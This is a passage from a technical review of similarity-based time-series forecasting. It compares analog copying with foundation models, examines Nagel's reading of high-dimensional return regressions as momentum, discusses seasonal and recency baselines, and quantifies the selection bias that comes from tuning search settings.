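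The noise term falls to σ²/k only if the continuations are independent. If every pair has correlation ρ, it is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the noise in any two matches has a correlation of ρ = 0.9, averaging ten matches leaves 91% of the noise variance of a single match, compared with 10% if the noise were independent. Overlapping matches can be this correlated, so it helps to keep only one from each stretch of the record.

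Platzer and colleagues (2021) tried 5, 15, 25, 50 and 75 matches on two versions of a chaotic model, with dimensions of about 8 and 12 and a little noise added to the archive. They gave the higher-dimensional version an archive a hundred times larger, so that its matches would be about as close. At short horizons, five matches gave the worst forecasts in both versions. Going from 25 matches to 50 or 75 raised the error in the lower-dimensional version, while anything from 15 to 75 worked about equally well in the higher-dimensional one. At longer horizons, 25 matches or fewer worked best in the lower-dimensional version. The best number of matches therefore depends on the horizon as well as the dimension, and a rule such as the square root of the archive size can only be a starting point.

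Fitting a regression to the matches can reduce the bias without closer matches. Platzer and colleagues (2020) show that the regression estimates the matrix J and so removes the part of the error proportional to the gap between the query and the average match. This requires enough matches. In one simulation with eight variables and nine matches, the estimate of J had an error of 2.66. Restricting each regression to five neighbouring variables cut this to 0.10. The error from changed rules remains in every case.

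### Copying the past as a competitor to large models

The best evidence for close matches comes from chaotic systems. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, compared simple copying with six time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many series to forecast a new one without further training. The copying method searches only the data given to the model, applies an exclusion zone, and copies what followed the single closest match. If it runs out of values to copy, it repeats the copied piece.

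They tested it on 135 simulated chaotic systems, with 20 random starting points for each. Each method used 512 past values to forecast the next 300, which span ten Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is 1/λ). Copying beat all six models on both forecast error and how well the predicted values reproduced the system's overall distribution. It also needed about a millionth of the computation of Chronos, one of the leading models.

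Copying also did well on four other tasks. On measurements from electronic circuits, its mean absolute error over 50 steps was 0.083, against 0.111 for the best foundation model. On electrocardiograms, it was 0.62 against 0.68. Copying tied for first on coupled oscillators and came third on a turbulent flow. The differences on electrocardiograms and turbulent flow are small compared with the variation between test cases.

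Zhang and Gilpin also measured this directly and found that, on average, the one-step error was proportional to the distance of the match. Both fell as the archive grew, at a rate close to N^(−1/D), as the theory of match distances predicts. The rate varied between systems and closely followed their dimensions, with a rank correlation of about 0.85.

These conditions are favourable because most of the systems were noiseless, had few dimensions and followed fixed rules. With short histories, Chronos did better than copying, partly because it can continue a local trend. Zhang and Gilpin say the method would have to be adapted to series whose behaviour drifts before it could serve as a baseline for weather, traffic or finance. Foundation models look much stronger on GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark, where *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) finds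 that three of them beat every statistical and neural baseline listed.

In *Noise Titration*, Wang (2026) tested foundation models on chaotic systems whose parameters drifted, and argues that the models fail because they match past patterns that no longer apply. On one system, the squared error of the newer Chronos-2 rose from 1.0 to 11.0 with drift. On another it fell from 54.9 to 46.9, although the forecasts were poor in both cases. Wang did not test copying itself, so this is only indirect evidence about similarity searches.

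Copying has another limit over long horizons. It ends in a loop, whereas chaotic motion never repeats exactly. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, avoid the loop with a small change. If z is the present state, c the closest past state and c′ the state that followed c, they predict

$$z_{\text{next}}=c'+\alpha(z-c).$$

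Setting α to zero gives plain copying. With other values, the forecast carries over part of the gap between the present and its match, and can behave chaotically. When Hemmer and colleagues trained the model only to predict the next steps, it often ended up copying. Training it to reproduce long-run behaviour gave different settings, especially for chaotic systems. Copying can therefore work well for the next few steps but poorly for simulating the system far ahead.

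### Reading a similarity score

A correlation of 0.95 means that two windows have nearly the same shape in the variables the search compared. It does not mean that the forecast has a 95% chance of being right, and it is not comparable with a score from a search that used different settings or a different archive.

A forecaster can test whether closer matches give better forecasts by running the search for many past dates and plotting forecast error against match distance. In a noiseless chaotic system, the error falls towards zero as the distance shrinks. With a noisy cycle, the error levels off at the noise level, and with a random walk it doesn't change with distance.

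The similarity score leaves out what happened after each matching period, which is also informative. Van den Dool found that the spread among forecasts from different matches was an excellent guide to their accuracy. The six years that most resembled 2014 split evenly in what happened next, which was a reason for caution however closely their earlier temperatures matched 2014's. But close agreement among forecasts is reassuring only if the matches come from separate periods.

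## Is the gain due to similarity, or to recency and season?

If closer matches give better forecasts in a backtest, the reason may be recency or season rather than similarity. Close matches are often recent or from the same season, and a forecaster can use recent or same-season values without searching for similar periods.

The distance formula explains why. Take a series with constant mean and variance s², and let ρₖ be the correlation between values k steps apart. The expected squared Euclidean distance between a query window of m points and the window k steps earlier is

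$$E[d^2]=2ms^2(1-\rho_k).$$

In a persistent series, ρₖ is highest at short lags. For a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.98, the expected squared distance is 0.04ms² one step back, 0.43ms² twelve steps back and nearly 2ms² in the distant past. If the series has a daily cycle, ρₖ rises again at lags of one day, two days and so on, so windows from the same time of day are closer on average than windows from other times.

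A search therefore tends to return the same few lags at every forecast date. A forecaster could fix those lags in advance, so only the accuracy the search adds beyond what those fixed lags give is due to similarity.

### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argue that models with more parameters than observations predict stock returns better than simple ones. Their main example forecasts monthly US stock market returns from 1926 to 2020. Kelly (2025) describes the design in *The Virtue of Complexity*. The inputs are 15 variables, including the dividend-price ratio, interest rates and the previous month's return. The model turns them into up to 12,000 features, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. It then fits a regression to only the latest 12 months.

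An investor who bought in proportion to the forecast, and bet on a fall when it was negative, would have earned an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation. Little of this came from holding the market. The part of the return that market exposure doesn't explain, called alpha, had a t-statistic of 2.9, above the usual significance threshold of about 2.

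Kelly's explanation is that more features better approximate the true relationship between the inputs and returns, which nobody knows. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2021) attributed much of the gain to an ability to predict recessions.

A model is unlikely to learn to predict returns from 12 noisy observations, because the inputs barely change in a year. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) shows that the regression amounts to a similarity search over a very short history.

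### How the regression becomes a weighted average

Let Z be a table with one row of features for each of the 12 past months, and r the list of returns that followed. With more features than months, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the 12 returns exactly. The version that Nagel examined uses the smallest set,

$$b=Z'(ZZ')^{-1}r.$$

If z holds the current features, the forecast is

$$z'b=w'r,\qquad w'=z'Z'(ZZ')^{-1}.$$

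The forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns. The weights depend on z′Z′, which multiplies the current month's features by each past month's and adds up the products. This sum is large when the two months are alike.

For sines and cosines this similarity takes a simple form. Suppose x and y are the 15 inputs in two different months, and ω is one set of random weights. The sine and cosine made from ω contribute

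$$\cos(2\omega'x)\cos(2\omega'y)+\sin(2\omega'x)\sin(2\omega'y)=\cos\big(2\omega'(x-y)\big).$$

Malamud and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution. Averaging over many draws then gives

$$e^{-2\lVert x-y\rVert^2},$$

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the inputs of the two months. The 12,000 features are a roundabout way of computing distances in 15 variables.

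Malamud and colleagues also rescaled each feature within the 12-month window, so the exact formula no longer holds. Nagel found that a small adjustment makes up for this. The adjusted formula's weights on the latest return had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the full regression, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.93.

A simplified case shows what happens when the inputs are persistent. Suppose they move like random walks whose monthly steps have a total variance of v. The squared distance to the inputs k months ago is then about kv, and the similarity is aᵏ, with a = e^(−2v). Any two past months j months apart have similarity aʲ. Putting these values into the formula for w gives a weight of a to the latest return and zero to the other eleven, so the forecast is

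$$\hat r_{t+1}=a\,r_t.$$

This is a momentum strategy, which buys after gains and sells after losses. It also takes smaller positions when the inputs are volatile. With v = 0.1, the forecast is 0.82 times the latest return, but only 0.45 times if the monthly steps double in size. Rescaling the features adds smaller positive weights on the older months. In the real data, the average weight was largest for the latest return and declined with age.

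The returns r do not appear in the formula for the weights w, except that the previous month's return is one of the 15 inputs. The regression therefore produces nearly the same weights whether or not momentum has been profitable. The 12 candidate months all come from the past year, so the most similar one is usually the most recent. With several decades of data, the same formula would give weight to distant months with similar conditions and average the returns that followed them.

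### Has the regression learned about momentum?

Nagel tested this explanation by writing down a momentum rule that needs no regression:

$$\hat r_{t+1}=\frac{0.05}{\sigma_x^2}\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,r_{t-k}.$$

The weights decline linearly from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest. The factor in front reduces the position when the average variance of the 15 inputs over the past year, σₓ², is high.

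Nagel compared the strategies by their information ratios, which divide alpha by the standard deviation of the returns that market exposure doesn't explain. The ratio was 0.255 for the 12,000-feature regression and 0.388 for the simple rule. Controlling for the simple rule's returns removed about two-thirds of the regression's alpha and reduced its t-statistic from 2.42 to 0.95, so the remaining alpha was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The simple rule also explains the regression's apparent skill at predicting recessions, because the rule holds less stock whenever the inputs become volatile.

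The overlap alone is inconclusive, since the regression could have learned from the data that momentum works. In one experiment, Nagel therefore added an artificial component to the returns that made gains tend to precede losses. A method that learned this pattern would have made money, and one that learned nothing would have earned an alpha of about zero. The regression kept buying after gains, and its information ratio was −0.193. The t-statistic of −1.84 is just short of significance, but there is no sign that the regression adapted.

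Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reject the criticism. According to seminar slides by 양 (2025), *Virtue of Complexity*, they think a model would naturally miss the patterns when someone changes the returns but not the predictors. Nagel answers that the inputs include the previous month's return, the obvious variable for detecting reversals. He adds that if the inputs were unsuitable for detecting reversals, it would be strange that they worked for detecting momentum.

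Kelly and Malamud also ran a placebo test, using artificial inputs that were as persistent as the real ones and had the same correlations with each other, but had no relation to returns. The strategy stopped working with these inputs, which suggests that the real ones contain useful information.

Nagel objects that the artificial inputs had constant volatility. The placebo therefore removed the calm and turbulent periods that make the strategy change its positions, along with any information about future returns. The June 2025 version of Nagel's paper relied on the reversal experiment, and the August version added one that preserves the changes in volatility. It splits each input's monthly movement into a part predictable from the previous value and a shock, then flips the sign of each shock with a probability of one half. This keeps each shock's size and date but randomizes its direction.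 The regression's information ratio barely changed, at 0.228.

| Data | 12,000-feature regression | Adjusted distance formula | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.255 | 0.306 | 0.388 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.193 | −0.185 | −0.432 |
| Inputs with random signs | 0.228 | 0.278 | 0.388 |

As Nagel acknowledges, the volatility of the inputs may itself predict returns, and flipping the signs doesn't remove it. But together with the reversal experiment and the formula for the weights, the sign-flipping test is strong evidence that the strategy imposes momentum rather than learning it.

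The small sample supports the same conclusion. With 12 observations, a regression can estimate the coefficients in only 12 of the 12,000 directions in which they might vary. If the features are independent and equally important, the forecast's correlation with the true expected return is at most about √(12/12,000), or 0.03. Nagel calculates that the strategy could then earn an annual Sharpe ratio of only about 0.10, even if returns contained no noise. This is only a rough guide because the real features all derive from the same 15 inputs, but the reported Sharpe ratios are several times higher.

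A genuine similarity search should also do better with more history, but this strategy did best with the shortest window. Nagel contrasts it with a related method for individual stocks, which did much better with 360 months of data than with 12. Nagel considers the stock method more likely to have found lasting patterns.

### A simpler explanation still

Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel designed the momentum rule after studying the complex strategy, so the rule may be a distillation of that strategy rather than an independent benchmark. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) discuss this objection in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*.

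Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by using the plain average of the last 12 monthly returns, a common benchmark in earlier studies. When they gave the regression an intercept, its alpha over 1931–2020 had a t-statistic of 3.18. Controlling for the strategy based on the plain average lowered this to 1.46. From 1975 onwards, the t-statistic was only 0.97 even without the control.

They also replaced the predictors in each 12-month window with a block from a randomly chosen period and left the returns unchanged. In about two-thirds of 100 repetitions, the random predictors gave a slightly higher Sharpe ratio than the real ones.

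The result is less clear for the original design, which has no intercept. The control lowers its t-statistic from 2.96 to 1.88, which is still significant at the 10% level. Guo and colleagues argue that this design also gets its performance from the average return. Features that hardly change in a year act like a constant, so the regression can use them to reproduce the average. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's mean within the window, the t-statistic was 1.67 without any control.

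Researchers are still debating these models. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) compares the same type of regression with an even simpler benchmark, a forecast of zero.

### Repeating the last cycle

Seasonality can make a search look useful in much the same way. Neural forecasters usually receive a fixed number of recent values, and some researchers add a retrieval method that supplies information from older data. One such method, RAFT, searches for the past windows most similar to the current one.

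Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, compared such methods with a rule that only repeats the last complete cycle. If the cycle has p steps, the forecast h steps ahead is

$$\hat y_{t+h}=y_{t-p+1+((h-1)\bmod p)}.$$

For hourly data with a daily cycle, this copies the last 24 values in order and then starts again. The simpler formula y₍ₜ₊ₕ₋ₚ₎ would use future values at horizons longer than one cycle.

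They trained six neural networks on seven standard benchmarks, giving each network only the last 12 values and having it forecast 96 to 720 steps. The table shows how much the mean squared error changed compared with using the networks alone. The second column gives the share of each benchmark's variation, after removing any straight-line trend, that falls at its most common period.

| Benchmark | Share at main period | Repeating the last cycle | RAFT |
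|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer 1, every 15 minutes | 0.16 | −44.3% | −21.2% |
| Road traffic | 0.31 | −36.7% | −39.9% |
| Electricity consumption | 0.60 | −32.5% | −31.9% |
| Transformer 1, hourly | 0.14 | −8.2% | −16.3% |
| Transformer 2, every 15 minutes | 0.09 | +3.7% | +0.4% |
| Transformer 2, hourly | 0.08 | +4.6% | +1.5% |
| Weather | 0.20 | +24.8% | +8.8% |

Repeating the last cycle beat RAFT on the first benchmark and matched it on electricity consumption. It achieved most of RAFT's gain on road traffic and about half on the hourly data from transformer 1, so searching for similar periods may add something on those two datasets. Neither method helped on data without a strong common cycle. Weather has clear cycles, but their lengths differ between variables, so no single value of p suits them all.

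These gains are large partly because the networks were given so little input. At a horizon of 96 steps on the first benchmark, cutting the input from 96 values to 12 raised the networks' average error from 0.332 to 0.834. Repeating the last cycle gave an error of 0.427, so the networks were more accurate than this when given a full day of input.

### Why the window length matters

Cakiroglu and colleagues explain the results by comparing the length of the window with that of the cycle. Twelve readings at 15-minute intervals cover three hours, which may not be enough to show the current position in the daily cycle, which they call the phase, or what the rest of the day looks like. A retrieval method can supply the missing information.

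The study puts a lower bound on the error of a forecast that uses only the window. Suppose the window covers m of the p positions in a cycle, and the values at the unseen positions still have a variance of at least u once the window is known. Over whole cycles, a fraction 1 − m/p of the targets falls at unseen positions, so the mean squared error is at least

$$u\left(1-\frac{m}{p}\right).$$

For 12 values and a cycle of 96, the fraction is 87.5%. The bound doesn't strictly apply to a trained network, which may have learned the cycle, but in the experiments the networks failed to make up the difference.

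Cakiroglu and colleagues used a small lookup method of their own to test whether retrieval helps less as the window grows. The method sorts values into five levels, finds earlier occurrences of the last three levels and averages what followed. On every benchmark where it helped with a window of 12 values, the benefit disappeared between 12 and 96 values. On the hourly data from transformer 1, which has a 24-step cycle, the benefit was gone by 24 values. On Weather, which has a typical cycle of 144 steps, it lasted beyond 48.

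Real benchmarks differ in many ways besides the cycle, so the same paper also reports 1,656 experiments on artificial series. These used five cycle lengths from 4 to 64 steps, four horizons from 4 to 32, and windows of 3 to 192 values. Across the combinations of cycle and horizon, the window length at which retrieval stopped helping had a correlation of 0.71 with the cycle length and −0.23 with the horizon. This window length grew less than proportionally with the cycle, from about six cycles when the cycle was 4 steps long to between one and two cycles when it was 64.

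The researchers then replaced the regular cycle with short patterns that recurred at random times. The past still contained similar episodes, but there was no phase to recover. The largest gains from retrieval fell from 7–19% to 0.7–2.7%. This is the most direct evidence that retrieval had helped mainly by supplying the phase, although the researchers ran this control with only one type of network.

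A window of 12 values is a deliberate stress test. RAFT's original evaluation mostly used windows of 720 values, which cover both the daily and the weekly cycle in hourly data, so a window too short to show those cycles cannot explain the gains reported there.

### Building the two baselines

A recency baseline uses the age of past values and ignores how similar they are. Suppose a similarity forecast at date t gives weight wₜ,ₖ to the outcome k steps back, and let w̄ₖ be the average of that weight over earlier forecast dates. Then

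$$\sum_k w_{t,k}\,y_{t-k}=\sum_k \bar w_k\,y_{t-k}+\sum_k (w_{t,k}-\bar w_k)\,y_{t-k}.$$

The first sum on the right is the recency baseline. The second is the change the search makes at this date, and including it should reduce the error if similarity is useful. A plain average of recent values, or one with steadily declining weights, is often close enough to this baseline. If the total weight changes with volatility, as in the stock-market example, the baseline should change with it.

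When a forecaster trains a model on the matches, the equivalent comparison is with the same model trained on the same number of recent periods. For example, Serafin and Nitka's regression on the 182 most similar days needs to be compared with a regression on the latest 182 days.

The seasonal baseline repeats the last cycle or averages several. A fair baseline averages as many cycles as the search averages matches, because averaging reduces noise whether or not the matches are well chosen. Suppose the series is a fixed cycle plus independent noise of variance σ². A search that averages ten windows from the right point in the cycle has an expected squared error of 1.1σ², while copying one cycle has an error of 2σ². The search's error is 45% lower entirely because of averaging. If the pattern drifts, the baseline could perhaps give more weight to recent cycles.

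A badly chosen cycle length makes the baseline too easy to beat. Cakiroglu and colleagues used a one-week cycle for electricity consumption and traffic, where weekends differ from working days. On the Weather dataset, choosing a separate lag for each variable cut the loss from 24.8% to 12.6%.

Many series are both persistent and seasonal, so a search should have to beat the two baselines combined. One way to check is to regress the actual outcomes on all three forecasts. If the coefficient on the similarity forecast is close to zero, the search adds nothing beyond the baselines. Nagel's comparison of strategy returns uses the same logic.

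A forecast that fails this check can still be accurate, but knowing why it is accurate helps a forecaster judge when it might stop working. Almost all the stock-market strategy's gains came before the 1970s, and the simple momentum rule gained and lost in the same periods.

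## How much does choosing the best window inflate measured accuracy?

A similarity search can beat both baselines in a backtest just because the analyst tried many versions and kept the one with the best score. Every score depends partly on chance, and chance has usually helped the best-scoring version more than the others. The size of this selection bias depends on how many versions the analyst compared, how much they differ and how many forecasts went into each score.

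### Which choices cause the bias?

Choosing windows by similarity doesn't inflate measured accuracy if the analyst fixes the distance measure, the window length and the number of matches in advance. At each forecast date, the search picks the candidates closest to the query window using only values known at that date, so luck in the later outcome can't influence the choice. The average error over later dates is therefore a fair estimate of the rule's accuracy, even if the archive holds a million candidates and every match is due to chance. Spurious matches make the forecasts worse, but the measured error includes that loss.

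Choosing the best window inflates measured accuracy when the same outcomes are used to choose the window and to score it. An analyst might train the same model on each of 100 past windows and keep the version that would have had the smallest error over the last 50 days. The score over those 50 days overstates the chosen version's accuracy, but the score over the next 50 days does not have this bias because those days played no part in the choice.

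The same thing can happen when an analyst chooses the search rule. If the analyst backtests many combinations of distance measure, window length and number of matches and keeps the best one, its backtest score is biased, even if each search looked only at inputs.

The direction of the bias follows from a short argument. Let Sⱼ be the measured mean squared error of option j and θⱼ its true value. For an option fixed in advance, the expected value of Sⱼ is θⱼ. The lowest score can't be higher than the score of any particular option, so

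$$E\Big[\min_j S_j\Big]\;\le\;\min_j \theta_j.$$

The lowest measured error among the candidate windows is, on average, lower than the true error of even the best window, and the window that produced it may not be the best one.

### How large is the bias?

Suppose that 100 candidate windows are equally good, so a model trained on any of them has a true mean squared error of 1.0. The analyst scores each on 50 forecasts, and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution. A single squared error then has mean 1 and variance 2, so a score based on n forecasts has a standard deviation of √(2/n), which is 0.2 for n = 50. The best of N scores lies about E_N standard deviations below the mean, where E_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws:

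$$E\Big[\min_j S_j\Big]\approx 1-E_N\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For 100 candidates, E_N is 2.51, which gives an expected lowest error of 0.50. This is somewhat too low because a mean squared error can't fall below zero, which makes very low scores rarer than the normal distribution implies. The exact distribution (chi-squared with 50 degrees of freedom, divided by 50) gives 0.57. The analyst would report an error 43% below the true one, since the chosen window's expected error on new data is 1.0, the same as every other window's.

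| Forecasts per score | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Quadrupling the number of forecasts roughly halves the bias, while testing ten times as many candidates increases it by much less than a factor of ten. But correlated errors make a set of forecasts less informative, and forecasts several steps ahead often have correlated errors because their horizons overlap. If errors follow a first-order autoregression with a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive days, 50 forecasts provide as much information about the mean squared error as 30 independent ones, and the best of 100 scores drops to about 0.47.

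Correlation between candidates works the other way. If a month was easy to forecast, every candidate's score improves, and this shared luck doesn't affect which one wins. When any two scores have correlation ρ, only the remaining part of the noise matters:

$$E\Big[\min_j S_j\Big]\approx 1-E_N\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

If the correlation between candidates' scores is ρ = 0.9, the best score among 100 candidates over 50 forecasts is about 0.84. For normal errors, the correlation between scores is the square of the correlation between forecast errors. Forecast errors correlated at 0.9 therefore give scores correlated at 0.81, and the best score is then about 0.79.

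In practice some candidates really are better than others, so part of the winner's advantage is real. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true errors across candidates and s the standard deviation of a score's noise. If both are roughly normal, the share of the winner's apparent advantage over the average candidate that will persist on new data is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+(1-\rho)s^2}.$$

With τ = 0.05 and 50 forecasts, the share is 6% if the scores are independent and 38% if they have a correlation of 0.9. With 1,000 forecasts and independent scores, it is 56%. Choosing by past performance can therefore be worthwhile even when the winning score is badly inflated, but it is a mistake to quote that score as the expected accuracy.

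### How search settings multiply

Analysts rarely set out to compare a thousand rules, but a few choices of each kind soon add up to that many. With four distances, six window lengths, four possible input variables and five values of k, there are 15 ways to choose at least one variable and

$$4\times 6\times 15\times 5=1{,}800$$

combinations. Trying each with and without normalising doubles the number. The eight variables in Serafin and Nitka's electricity study would allow 255 variable sets on their own.

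The effective number of settings is smaller than the number tried, because a search with 25 matches gives nearly the same forecasts as one with 26. But the count should also include settings that the analyst abandoned after a quick look at the results, which seldom appear in the published work.

In *Measuring Financial Time Series Similarity*, Dolphin, Smyth and colleagues (2021) forecast next month's return for 160 large stocks. They searched the six months before the query for stocks whose returns over twelve months had followed a similar course, then took a weighted average of the returns that came next. They compared six similarity metrics, each with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 matches, and published results for much of this grid of 30 combinations.

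The average absolute errors ranged from 0.0882 to 0.0911, so the worst combination's error was about 3% higher than the best's. The metric that Dolphin and colleagues proposed had the lowest error at every number of matches. That consistency is reassuring, and readers could not have seen it if the paper had reported only the best result. With ten matches, though, the metric's lead over a close variant was 0.0001, which was not statistically significant.

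The proposed metric also had its own setting, a weight w that determines how much each of its two measures counts. One measure compares the total return over the twelve months, and the other compares the month-by-month pattern. To choose w, Dolphin and colleagues took every case in the data as a query and measured the error of its 20 closest matches at different weights. Values between 0.4 and 0.5 did best, and they used 0.5. The tuning cases included the ones on which they later tested the metric, so the comparison is slightly unfair to metrics that had no such setting, though one weight chosen on so many cases probably adds little bias.

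They then simulated an investor who bought the five stocks with the highest forecasts each month for 172 months. With ten matches, the portfolio based on the proposed metric returned 15.9% a year, and those based on the other five metrics returned between 13.6% and 15.5%. The metric that ranked second on returns had ranked fifth of six on forecast error, and the one that ranked second on error ranked fourth on returns. An analyst could therefore pick a different runner-up by switching between the two measures.

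The differences in returns are also no larger than luck could explain. The strategies had a volatility of about 21% a year. If all six were equally good and their monthly returns had a correlation of 0.9, the best would beat the average of the six by about 2.3 percentage points a year over this period. The actual gap was 1.2 points. Dolphin and colleagues found that the proposed metric earned significantly more than three of the others, but their test used 100 repetitions, each leaving out a random 20% of the stocks. All the repetitions covered the same months, so they reduce the influence of a few lucky stocks but provide little evidence about whether the ranking would hold in another period.

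### Tuning can make the forecasts worse

In the example of 100 equally good windows, choosing the luckiest one did no harm except to the score. Tuning can also lead to settings that are worse than the ones the analyst started with. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated this with a method closely related to a similarity search. Their program classified a new case by a weighted sum over the training cases, in which the influence of a training case x′ on a new case x depended on

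$$e^{-\eta\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}.$$

The setting η controls how quickly influence fades with distance. A more flexible version tunes a separate η for each variable, which sets how much that variable counts in the distance.

They first generated 1,000 artificial samples of 64 points each and tuned the flexible version on each one to minimize the cross-validation error. This error is measured by repeatedly leaving out part of the data, training on the rest and testing on the part left out. It kept falling throughout the tuning. The true error, which they could calculate because they had created the data, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the tuning was now fitting chance patterns in each sample.

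They also compared the two versions on 13 standard datasets. The flexible version becomes the simple one when all its η values are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. The table shows four of the results. The selection score is the sum of squared errors when each training case is left out in turn, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Variables | Selection score, one η | Selection score, one η per variable | Test error, one η | Test error, one η per variable |
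|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 13 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| german | 20 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| waveform | 21 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| image | 18 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

On eight of the 13 datasets, the flexible version scored better in selection but had worse test error. It was significantly more accurate only on the image dataset, which had 1,300 training cases, compared with 170 for the heart dataset. A forecaster who tunes the weight of each variable in a distance measure will probably have a similar problem when the backtest is short.

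Cawley and Talbot then measured how much tuning inflates the reported accuracy. In one procedure, they tuned the simple version once on all the data and then ran cross-validation with the settings fixed. In the other, they repeated the tuning inside each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training data. The first procedure gave a lower error on all 13 datasets. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. On the thyroid data, the error was 3.7% with the first procedure and 4.3% with the second. They tuned only two settings, yet on many of the datasets the bias was about as large as the differences between competing methods.

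The bias also varied between methods, so it can change which method appears best. Another common procedure tunes on the first five of many random splits of a dataset and uses the median settings for all of them. Three classifiers performed almost equally well under fair testing, but when Cawley and Talbot used the median procedure for just one, that classifier appeared significantly better than the other two. The use of some test cases for tuning explains only part of this advantage. It persisted in artificial data with no such overlap, because the median of five noisy choices is better than most of the five.

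Cawley and Talbot's remedy is to treat the choice of settings as part of training and repeat it every time the model is trained on new data. Forecasters can do this for time series with nested validation. To reduce the overfitting itself, Cawley and Talbot suggest tuning fewer settings, stopping the tuning early, or averaging over several settings. A larger validation set also helps. In one experiment, settings chosen on 256 cases clustered much more closely around the true optimum than settings chosen on 64. These figures are for classification with independent cases. Consecutive forecasts are usually correlated, so the same number of them would provide less protection.

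### Choosing observations by "fit"

One method from finance deliberately uses outcomes to decide which past observations to include. Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2023), in *Relevance-Based Prediction*, give each past observation a relevance to the present, based on how similar the two are and how unusual each one is. If xᵢ holds the variables in a past period, xₜ those in the present and x̄ the averages, their formula simplifies to

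$$r_{it}=(x_i-\bar x)\,\Omega^{-1}(x_t-\bar x)',$$

where Ω is the covariance matrix of the variables. Its inverse puts them on a common scale and allows for the correlations between them.

The most relevant period often differs from the most similar one, on the reasoning that unusual periods carry more information. If a single variable is now one standard deviation above average, a past period at the same level has a relevance of 1, while a period three standard deviations above average has a relevance of 3. Weighting outcomes by relevance gives exactly the same result as linear regression if the forecast uses every observation.

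The method departs from linear regression by dropping observations whose relevance is below a threshold. Relevance depends only on inputs, but the choice of threshold does not. For each candidate threshold, the method calculates the weights wₜ that the past observations would receive and compares them with the outcomes y:

$$\text{fit}_t=\operatorname{corr}(w_t,\,y)^2.$$

Fit is high if the periods with large weights had unusually high outcomes, or unusually low ones. The 2023 version of the method tries different thresholds and sets of variables for each forecast and uses the combination with the highest fit.

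The outcomes in this formula are all in the past, so a later out-of-sample score remains fair if the analyst has fixed everything else. However, the selected fit is the highest of many, so chance inflates it. If the weights are unrelated to the outcomes, the expected fit of a single setting is 1/(N − 1) for N independent observations, or 0.016 with 63 annual observations. The best of 24 independent settings would have an expected fit of about 0.08. Real settings overlap, so the expected fit of the best one lies between these two values.

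Czasonis and colleagues argue that their approach limits overfitting. They calculate fit over all N observations, including those that the threshold drops, so a small group of observations gets a high fit only if its outcomes stand out from the rest. In *The Virtue of Transparency* (2024), Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington also average the forecasts from every combination of threshold and variables, weighted by an adjusted fit, instead of using only the best combination. Cawley and Talbot suggest averaging as one remedy, and it should make the forecast less sensitive to one lucky combination.

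The adjustment adds a term for how differently the retained and dropped observations behave, then multiplies the total by the number of variables, K. *Confidence Revisited* (Czasonis, Kritzman and colleagues, 2025) justifies the multiplication partly on the grounds that weights based on few variables are more likely to show a spurious relationship. This reasoning is doubtful for any single combination. When the weights are unrelated to the outcomes, the expected fit is 1/(N − 1) however many variables went into them. Multiplying by K therefore gives six useless variables about six times the weight of one.

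The evidence so far comes mainly from simulations. In the 2023 paper, the data switched between two regimes. Variables A and B determined the outcome in one, and C and D in the other. For each forecast, the method chose among ten thresholds and three sets of variables (A and B, C and D, or all four). Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the outcomes, compared with 0.54 for linear regression. Forecasts with a higher fit also tended to have smaller errors (the correlation was −0.43). But the outcomes contained no random noise, and the method's options included the correct set of variables for each regime.

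The 2024 paper made the test harder by adding noise and allowing all 15 sets of variables. The method still clearly outperformed linear regression, with a correlation with outcomes of 0.57 against 0.25, although Czasonis and colleagues caution that the result may be specific to the simulation. *Confidence Revisited* applies the method to the US federal funds rate, using yearly data for 1961–2023 and a grid of 24 combinations. The method predicted a rise of 0.9 percentage points for 2023, when the actual rise was 1.2, but a single forecast is too little to judge it by.

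None of these comparisons isolates how much fit contributes. A direct test would forecast new data with the fit-weighted average, with a plain average of the same combinations, and with one threshold and set of variables fixed in advance. If fit identifies useful observations, the fit-weighted forecast should be the most accurate. Another check is to shuffle the past outcomes, which removes any real relationship between them and the variables, and see how high the best fit still gets.

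### Choosing the window size and the test period

A forecaster who trains on the most recent data must still choose the length of the training window. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that a test with one arbitrary window size may miss real predictive ability that another size would reveal. They also warn that if the analyst tries many sizes and reports the most favourable result, a useless model may pass the test.

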